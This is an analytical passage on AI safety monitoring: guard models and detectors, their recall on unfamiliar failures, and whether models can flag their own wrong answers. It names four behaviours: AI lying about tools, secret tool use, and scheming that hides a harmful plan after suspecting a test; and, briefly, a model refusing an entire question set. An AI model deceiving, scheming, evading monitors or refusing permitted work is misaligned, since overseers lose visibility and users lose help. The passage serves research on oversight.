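Feng and colleagues had a language model search samples of the training data for each of these failures. It usually found matches in less than 1% of cases, and the researchers attributed most of those matches to the language model's mistakes. The rate was 7.8% for controlling behaviour. The guard models also caught this failure most often, so it may not have been entirely new to them.

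The researchers then added detectors. One used perplexity, from a language model trained on the safe conversations, and another used the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's internal values from those for safe conversations. The combined score was

guard score + λ × detector score,

where λ was as large as possible without reducing the share of familiar harmful conversations caught. They set every threshold so that the monitor flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. These are the recall figures for Gemma 2 9B, a model with 9 billion parameters:

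| Test set | Conversations | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis | With Mahalanobis and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harm | 784 | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 583 | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about tools | 1,458 | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Secret tool use | 1,488 | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 1,998 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 1,006 | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
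| Extreme flattery | 2,203 | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling the user | 1,499 | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average | | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

Feng and colleagues summarise this as a rise in average recall from 39% to 45%, but those averages include the familiar harm in the first row. Over the seven held-out failures alone, adding both detectors to the guard model raises average recall from 31% to 39%.

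The detectors helped with jailbreaks and scheming but hardly at all with tools and code. Perplexity averages surprise over the whole conversation, so a short lie barely raises it. If a conversation has 100 word fragments with 3 bits of surprise each, and five of them rise to 15 bits, the average rises only to 3.6. Flattery raises the average more because it spreads unusual words through the whole answer.

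How well the Mahalanobis detector works depends on which differences the guard model represents. In the largest model (32 billion parameters), the internal values for familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. The detector helped most, in relative terms, with failures far from that line, such as insecure code, but even there it raised recall only from 0% to 3.2%.

The detector's performance also depended on which internal values it used. Feng and colleagues tried six options on Gemma 2 9B. The guard model's values at the last word fragment gave an average recall of 44.8%, while the other five options gave between 39.3% and 40.6%, barely better than no detector. This makes sense because the guard model makes its decision at that fragment. But a developer with no examples of future failures would have to rely on that reasoning without results to confirm it.

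Disagreement did not help. Five guard models together caught slightly less than one, because their scores were so similar.

### Larger models and broader training

The underlying language models had almost certainly read about lying, data theft and insecure code before anyone turned them into guard models. They still missed nearly every example, so knowledge from general reading does not automatically become a flag. Whether larger models do better is less clear than the overall trend suggests. The figures below are average recall, including familiar harm:

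| Model | Guard model alone | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 29.3% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.0% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 36.0% | 43.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.5% | 34.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.8% | 45.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 40.4% | 40.8% |

The guard models improved with size in both families, but with the detectors added, the largest Gemma model did worse than the middle one. Feng and colleagues think they may have trained it badly, since they used the same settings for every size. Results also varied widely by type of failure. The smallest Qwen guard model caught 36% of the scheming conversations while the largest caught only 25%, and no guard model caught more than about 3% of the failures involving tools or code.

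In Feng and colleagues' most striking comparison, the small guard model Qwen2.5 1.5B reached 36.7% with detectors, while Qwen2.5 32B, which is about 20 times larger, reached 36.0% without them. The small system needs much less compute, even though the perplexity detector requires a second small model. But the margin is less than one percentage point, and the result did not hold for the Gemma family, where the 2B model with both detectors reached 34.8% and the 9B guard model alone reached 38.8%.

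Broader training data might help more than size. The researchers tested this by adding six of the seven failures to the training set and measuring recall on the seventh. Because some of the failures resemble each other, they also trained separate guard models, each with one extra failure, and counted a conversation as caught if any of these models flagged it. For Gemma 2 9B, a single model trained on all six failures had higher recall than the separate models on scheming (82% against 58%) and secret tool use (41% against 24%). Its recall was lower on jailbreaks (61% against 69%) and still only 2% on insecure code. Training on a broader set of failures seems to help models learn something general about certain failures, but not reliably.

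The researchers also asked language models that had learned to follow instructions, but had no specialised safety training, to score each conversation using written principles. This is closer to telling a capable model to flag problems. Gemma 2 9B caught 18% on average. The other five models caught nothing at the 1% threshold, because they had given poor scores to some safe conversations and the threshold therefore had to be very strict. Gemma's recall on secret tool use was 15%, better than the 8.5% of the best combination in the main table. All of these models are small, and a much more capable one might follow the same instructions far better.

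### Harmless conversations in Swahili

An input can be unfamiliar and harmless. To measure how often detectors would flag such inputs, Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. They kept the thresholds that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations:

| Monitor | Safe Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis | 98.4% |
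| With both | 97.8% |
| With Mahalanobis, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 7.6% |

The Mahalanobis detector worked as designed, because the conversations it flagged were unlike its training data. But they were harmless, and a company that blocked every flagged conversation would have shut out nearly all of its Swahili speakers.

Twenty safe examples were enough to fix most of the problem, and average recall on the harmful conversations stayed at 44.8%. Feng and colleagues reasonably take this to suggest that developers can remove false alarms with few examples once they have confirmed that the alarms are false. But someone still has to find each harmless kind of input and check that it is harmless. After the repair, the detector will probably also flag fewer harmful conversations in Swahili, so the guard model has to catch more of them.

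### Learning only what is safe

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, drop harmful examples from training altogether. Their system, T3, works as follows:

1. Three existing language models turn each prompt into a list of numbers, placing prompts with similar meanings close together.
2. For each of the three lists, T3 computes four measures of how the prompt sits among its neighbours, such as whether it falls close to any known safe prompt.
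3. A statistical model learns which combinations of these twelve measures are normal for about 40,000 safe prompts.
4. T3 flags prompts with unusual combinations.

Two of the four measures also depend on the other prompts in the test, so a prompt's score can change with its batch.

T3 has two versions, which use different statistical models in the third step. The table gives results for one of them. The last column shows the share of safe prompts that this version flags when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the harmful ones.

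| Benchmark | AUC | Safe prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 0.99 | 2% |
| PolyGuard Code (policy violations involving code) | 1.00 | 1% |
| Civil Comments (toxic comments) | 0.97 | 17% |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 0.96 | 17% |
| JailbreakBench (harmful requests) | 0.86 | 45% |
| BeaverTails (harmful questions and answers) | 0.61 | 88% |

On OffensEval, T3 reduced false alarms about 26-fold compared with Perspective API, a commercial service that flagged 52% of safe prompts. Ganguly and colleagues report a 37-fold reduction because they compare T3 with a method that flagged 75%, which they call the best alternative even though their own results include Perspective API. On Civil Comments, Perspective API did slightly better than T3.

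The best scores may also overstate how well T3 recognises harm. The harmful examples came from each benchmark, while the safe ones came from the researchers' own collection of instructions and questions for chatbots, so a detector that flagged every social media post, offensive or not, would do very well on OffensEval. The same doubt applies to other languages. T3 was trained on safe English text and had an AUC of about 0.98 on toxic prompts in each of 14 languages, but a detector that flagged everything in Japanese would also do well on toxic Japanese. MOOD's Swahili test shows that this can happen with a different detector. To rule it out for T3, researchers would have to test it on harmless prompts in the same languages.

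Two other tests show T3's limits. On OR-Bench, a set of safe prompts that look risky, the two versions of T3 flagged 22% and 25% of safe prompts when they caught 95% of the harmful ones. Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, flagged 15%. The researchers also used pairs of responses, one preferred by people and one rejected, and treated the preferred ones as safe. Neither T3 nor any other method did better than chance. Ganguly and colleagues point out that the preferred responses contained a lot of profanity and closely resembled the rejected ones. They conclude that T3 works when safe and harmful text occupy separate regions and fails when the regions overlap. T3 can still detect harmful requests worded to look harmless, with an AUC of 0.98 on a set of them.

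The two 2026 papers differ on whether general-purpose or task-trained models are better for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Ganguly and colleagues use general-purpose models because they think training a model for a specific task breaks up the pattern that makes unusual text stand out. Feng and colleagues got better results from a model trained for the task. Because the papers use different detectors and data, comparing their results doesn't show which approach is better.

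### Forty-five catches in a million

A monitor with MOOD's recall could still be hard to use. Suppose that one input in 10,000 is illegal and that the monitor has a recall of 45% and a false-positive rate of 1%. For every million inputs:

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| Legal | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only about one alarm in 220 is real. Reviewing all the alarms at two minutes each would take a person about 335 hours. A guard model with 39% recall at the same false-positive rate would catch 39 real cases per million inputs, six fewer than the detectors.

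These figures apply if all the legal inputs are familiar. If 1% of them were in a language that was not in the detector's training data, and the detector flagged 98% of those, false alarms would nearly double to about 19,700.

A stricter threshold reduces both the work and the benefit. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, Feng and colleagues measured an average recall of about 36% with both detectors and 34% with the guard model alone. A million inputs would produce about 5,000 false alarms and 36 catches, two more than with the guard model alone.

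The developer could instead send all the alarms to a slower and more accurate check. If that check forwarded 90% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones, people would review about 140 cases, about 40 of them real. That workload is manageable, so a monitor could be useful when combined with a second check. But the 55 illegal inputs that the first monitor accepted would never reach the second check.

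### Models that notice a test

Language models sometimes remark on an unusual input without being asked. Feng and colleagues report that recent models increasingly show evaluation awareness in their written reasoning, meaning they mention that they are probably being tested rather than in ordinary use. They cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a report on the model published in November 2025.

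This is some evidence that a departure from normal use can show up in what a capable model computes, even without a separate detector. Being tested is a narrow kind of departure, though, and a model's training data may include a lot about tests. To judge how well a model's remarks about being tested work as a detector, researchers would need to know how often it also makes them when a real person is asking for help. A model could also recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting its remarks could underestimate how often it recognises tests.

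A model that notices something unusual may not report it. In MOOD's scheming conversations, the assistant writes in its reasoning that it suspects a test, and it hides a harmful plan in response.

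## Experiments on models checking their own answers

A model can get a familiar question wrong, and a detector of unfamiliar inputs isn't designed to catch that. But the model might still detect that its answer is bad, or that it has no good answer. Researchers have tested this mostly on language models, because they can ask these models how sure they are. An illegal input here is usually a question that the model gets wrong, or one that has no definite answer.

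### Confidence and abstention

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with these results:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 380 | 95% |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% |
| 60% | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 30% | 100 | 30 | 30% |

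The model is overconfident in the two middle rows. The gap between its confidence and the share of answers it gets right averages 5 percentage points, weighted by the number of answers in each row. Researchers call this weighted average the expected calibration error.

Suppose the model says "I don't know" whenever its confidence is below 70%, and declines 300 questions as a result. It would have got 170 of them wrong, which is 61% of its 280 errors, so its recall is 61%. It would have got the other 130 right, which is 18% of its 720 correct answers, so its false-positive rate is 18%.

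Good calibration doesn't guarantee useful abstention. A model that got 72% of these questions right and gave every answer 72% confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't help it choose which questions to decline. Even a badly overconfident model could do better. If it gave every right answer 99% confidence and every wrong one 95%, a threshold of 97% would separate them perfectly.

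### What Anthropic's models could predict in 2022

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested language models of four sizes, the largest with 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest model was well calibrated, and calibration nearly always improved with size. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the largest model seemed biased against choosing that option.

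Kadavath and colleagues also had each model write an answer and then asked it whether that answer was true. The answers the largest model rated as probably true were correct far more often than its answers overall. This difference grew with model size, which the researchers take as a sign that checking improves faster than answering. The models judged short answers better if they were first shown several of their own attempts at the question. However, models of every size were better at judging a small model's answers than a large one's.

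A third experiment trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each question, and if 20 were correct, the prediction to aim for was two-thirds. They trained one version on trivia alone and another on the first four tasks below. The figures are AUCs for the largest model:

| Task | Trained on trivia | Trained on four tasks |
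|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School maths problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Both sides of the dispute can cite this table. A model trained only on trivia could partly predict which arithmetic and programming questions it would answer correctly, and larger models generalised better. But training on a task improved predictions for that task much more than training on trivia did, and the trivia-trained model gave almost every story-completion question a low score. The model may also have learned how hard a question is for models in general, rather than what it knows itself. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models with different training data and found that each predicted its own successes only somewhat better than the other's.

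### Why guessing pays

A language model can be well calibrated and still make things up. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues trace such errors to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large collection of text. Suppose someone uses the model's probabilities to sort a mixture of statements, half valid and half false, and sorts 10% of them wrongly. They prove that the model will then produce errors at least about 20% of the time when it writes, apart from usually small corrections. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't read. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the theorem predicts that the model will make up at least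 about 20% of the birthdays it gives.

This happens because the model is calibrated. If it has no information about someone's birthday, it can assign equal probability to all 365 dates, which accurately reflects its uncertainty. But when it has to write an answer, it outputs one of those dates.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, but developers mostly judge models by tests that reward guessing. A correct answer usually earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right raises the expected score. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

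They propose stating a confidence target t in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a target of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper gives it as 2, but this doesn't fit the formula.) A model that is 60% sure expects to lose 0.6 points by answering, and one that is 90% sure expects to gain 0.6.

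This explanation gives some support to people who expect models to flag their own bad answers, because it suggests that developers have been rewarding the wrong behaviour. But better marking may not be enough, because a model can follow the rule perfectly only if its estimate of p is accurate, including on questions unlike those it trained on.

### Questions with no answer

If someone asks how much of a drug to give a dog but doesn't mention its weight, and the dose depends on weight, the right response is to ask for it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets to test whether language models withhold an answer when they should. Some questions lacked essential information or rested on a false premise, and others had no known answer, an outdated one or one that depends on opinion. The researchers also made new questions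 by deleting the background from maths and science problems.

Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions about unknown facts to almost zero on a medical dataset. Size made little difference. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters did about equally well, even though the larger one is much better at most other tasks. (Another language model decided which responses counted as abstentions, and it agreed with people 88% of the time.)

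Training for reasoning made models worse at abstaining. In this training, a model practises working through problems in writing before answering, and is often rewarded for correct answers. Two models trained to reason had 24% lower recall on average than the models they were built from. They did worse even on maths and science, the subjects they had practised most, and often invented the missing information. Letting them reason for longer generally made their answers more accurate but did not make them abstain more.

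The models' reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models have some internal signal of whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. In these cases the model's computation did reflect the departure, as the argument for self-monitoring requires, but the model didn't flag it to the user. Kirichenko and colleagues raised abstention considerably by telling models in advance when they shouldn't answer, but they don't think such instructions fix the underlying problem.

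The wording of the question also matters. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked six fairly small models about things that don't exist. The models made something up 33.4% of the time when asked what an invented concept meant, and 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. A model can therefore have enough information to flag a question but not use it unless asked whether the concept exists.

### Abstention in the models of 2026

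AbstentionBench tested models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and o1. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models on 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. Each question had two versions, one with the correct answer among the options and one with a wrong answer in its place, and the model could abstain in both. The table shows the results for five of the models. Its last column follows approximately from the paper's accuracy figures but isn't in the paper itself.

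| Model | Abstains, right answer present | Abstains, right answer removed | Correct when it answers, right answer present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 92% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 58% |

Removing the right answer raised abstention by an average of just 5 percentage points across all eight models. The change was statistically significant only for Astra and Fable 5.1. Wilcox and colleagues conclude that a model that abstains often does not necessarily abstain on the right questions.

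The scoring counts every abstention as false when the right answer is among the options. This seems too harsh, because a model that can't answer a question should abstain even if the right answer is listed. Astra was right about 92% of the time when it did answer, so it was probably declining many questions it would have got wrong. With the right answer removed, Astra still picked a wrong option about 26% of the time, which is harder to defend because a model that can answer the question should detect that the answer is missing. Some of the questions may be faulty, since language models wrote and checked them and no Arctic scientist reviewed any.

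Results on factual questions are more encouraging. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, runs a benchmark that adds one point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives none for an abstention. Scores run from −100 to 100. When the benchmark was new, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By September 2026, Astra led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* with 44. A revised version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), removed questions that had become too easy, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads it with 54.

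The published scores are enough to work out roughly how three models divided their answers:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (original version) | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (revised version) | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (revised version) | 59% | 5% | 37% |

Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, but Carbon was much better at abstaining when it couldn't answer correctly. Carbon gave a wrong answer to only 11% of the questions it didn't get right, compared with about 69% for Fable 5.1 and 86% for GPT-5.5. Capable models can therefore be good at abstaining, at least for factual recall.

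A model can have a low rate of wrong answers without having good judgement. In September, a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate on the original version, 1%, and a program that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The scores also don't show how many of the questions Carbon declined it would have got right. Models can also decline for unrelated reasons. In *Relay-Bench* (2026), a test of long chains of reasoning, Claude Opus 4.7 gave only one wrong answer, but it refused every problem in one group of encoded questions, probably because of its safety restrictions.

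### A planted thought

A model's statements that it is unsure may only reproduce how people write about doubt. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether a model's reports depend on its internal state by changing that state directly. Lindsey recorded the pattern of internal values that a concept such as "bread" produces, added it to the model's internal values during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought.

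Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time when the injection had the right strength and location. They often did so before writing anything from which they could have inferred the concept. Lindsey stresses that the models usually failed and that injections are unlike anything a model encounters in ordinary use.

Another of his experiments is closer to checking an answer. He put the word "bread" into the model's response where it made no sense and then asked about it. The model replied that the word was an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread earlier in the conversation, the model accepted the word as intended. This suggests that the model was comparing its output with its own earlier state, which nobody reading the text could do. The experiment also shows that such a check can miss an error when the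 earlier state is wrong in the same way as the answer, because the two then match.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) looked for the cause in models whose weights are public. Gemma3-27B detected some injections and raised no false alarms. Before the later stages of its training, it reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. The researchers traced the reports to parts of the network that respond to a disturbance and suppress other parts that produce "no" by default. When they removed an internal pattern linked to refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, with false alarms in 7.3% of trials without an injection. Here, too, the network contained more evidence of a problem than it normally reported.

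*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) also found no false alarms in 30 ordinary trials with one model and 50 with another. Even with 50 trials, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%. The models often named the wrong concept, and "apple" was a common guess.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that these results show introspection. They added trials in which an unusual prompt pushed the model towards a concept without an injection, and four models frequently reported an injection anyway. The models may only be detecting that something is unusual, without distinguishing an unusual prompt from a change in their own internal state.

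This is a serious objection to the claim that models monitor their own thoughts, but it matters less for flagging. A hospital would benefit from an alarm that detected both strange images and disturbed calculations. The more serious problem for the hospital is that injections disturb the model's calculations artificially, while an ordinary wrong answer may involve no such disturbance.

### Marking one's own work

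A model that grades its own answers might also be too generous. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight language models ranked sets of answers to medical questions that included their own answers. Every model ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average.

Models favour their own answers partly because they know the answers are theirs. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) gave ten models text to grade and varied the label naming its author. All ten gave higher scores to text labelled as their own than to text labelled as another model's. In blind grading, the apparent preference for their own work disappeared once the researchers excluded two judges that could barely tell good answers from bad. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) likewise found that models rated an output more favourably when it was presented as their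 own than when it was attributed to another model.

Developers can remove labels fairly easily, for instance by asking for the check in a new conversation, but it is harder to tell whether the preference that remains is a bias. According to the review of earlier studies in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), when strong models give themselves high marks on tasks with checkable answers, their answers are mostly right. One of those studies compared answers of equal quality and found that eight of 20 judges favoured their own, while nine favoured the other model's. The paper describes the overall effect as real but small and uneven. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that reasoning models weren't necessarily less biased than ordinary ones.

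A model can approve its own mistakes even if it grades its own answers and other models' answers by the same standard. If it has wrongly learned that a drug is safe in pregnancy, it will recommend the drug and then mark the recommendation as correct, as it would if another model had made it.

### Shared blind spots

A check is less useful if the checker makes the same mistakes as the model, just as a second detector adds little if it misses the same inputs as the first. If a model gets 10% of cases wrong and a checker independently misses 10% of those errors, 1% of all cases are undetected errors. If the checker instead misses 70% of the errors because it tends to make the same mistakes as the model, undetected errors rise to 7% of all cases.

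A model can repeat the same error, so asking a question again may not reveal it. DeepSeek-V3 gave a different birthday each time it was asked, which showed that it was guessing. But when Kalai and colleagues asked it ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it always answered 2 or 3, although there is only one. Anyone who trusted an answer because the model repeated it could easily have accepted a wrong count.

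Different models share errors too. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions with ten options each. All 37 got the same 160 questions wrong. If the models had picked wrong options at random, about 23% of them would have agreed on the most common wrong answer to a question. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong option, and on six others 36 of them did. A mistake in the answer key would produce the same pattern, so some of this agreement may not reflect a shared blind spot.

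*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. Two related Llama models chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time, and one pair from different companies, with no publicly known connection, did so 99.87% of the time. More accurate models agreed more often. This may be partly because accurate models fail mainly on the hardest or most misleading questions, but it also means that checking an answer with a second model could become less useful as models improve.

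These figures don't translate directly into the 70% in the example, because a checker that would have made the same mistake might still notice it when it sees the answer written out. The figures also leave out questions that only one of the two models got wrong, on which the other could have helped. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) includes these questions by dividing the number of cases in which both models give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one is wrong. If each model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, and they give the same wrong answer to 10 and share no other errors, the measure is 10/30, or 33%, although each model would repeat half of the other's errors.

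### When checking is easier

People who expect models to catch their own errors can reply that checking is often easier than answering. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some trial and error, but checking 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. A model that can't reliably find the factors could still reject a wrong pair every time.

Reasoning helps when it replaces a guess with a step-by-step procedure. Asked how many Ds are in a word, for example, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spells the word out letter by letter and counts one. There may be no such procedure for finding a missing fact, and the models in AbstentionBench often used their extra reasoning to make up the fact.

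A test outside the model can help even more, because its result doesn't depend on the model's own judgment. Suppose 10% of the programs a model writes are wrong. The model's own review misses 70% of the wrong programs, while running the programs on test cases misses 20% of them, independently of the review. Then 1.4% of all the programs (10% × 70% × 20%) are wrong and missed by both checks. The figure will be higher if the same model writes the test cases, because it may misinterpret the task in the same way when writing both the programs and the tests.

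How far this reply holds depends on the task:

| Task | An outside check | Where the check falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | A calculator | The model may have set up the wrong sum |
| A computer program | Tests or a formal proof | The tests or specification may be incomplete |
| A recorded fact | A search for a reliable source | The source may be missing or wrong |
| A question with missing information | Asking the user | The model has to notice the gap first |
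| A diagnosis | Further examination | It may be slow, costly or impossible |

A model can't check a person's birthday any more easily than it can recall it, unless it has a record to look it up in. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could avoid making things up by answering a fixed list of questions from a database, using a calculator for sums, and otherwise saying "I don't know". Such a system is reliable because someone has defined in advance which questions it can answer, but it can't answer any others.

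A biopsy might independently check a classifier's reading of a chest X-ray that shows an unfamiliar disease, but a doctor is unlikely to order one if the classifier has labelled the image healthy.
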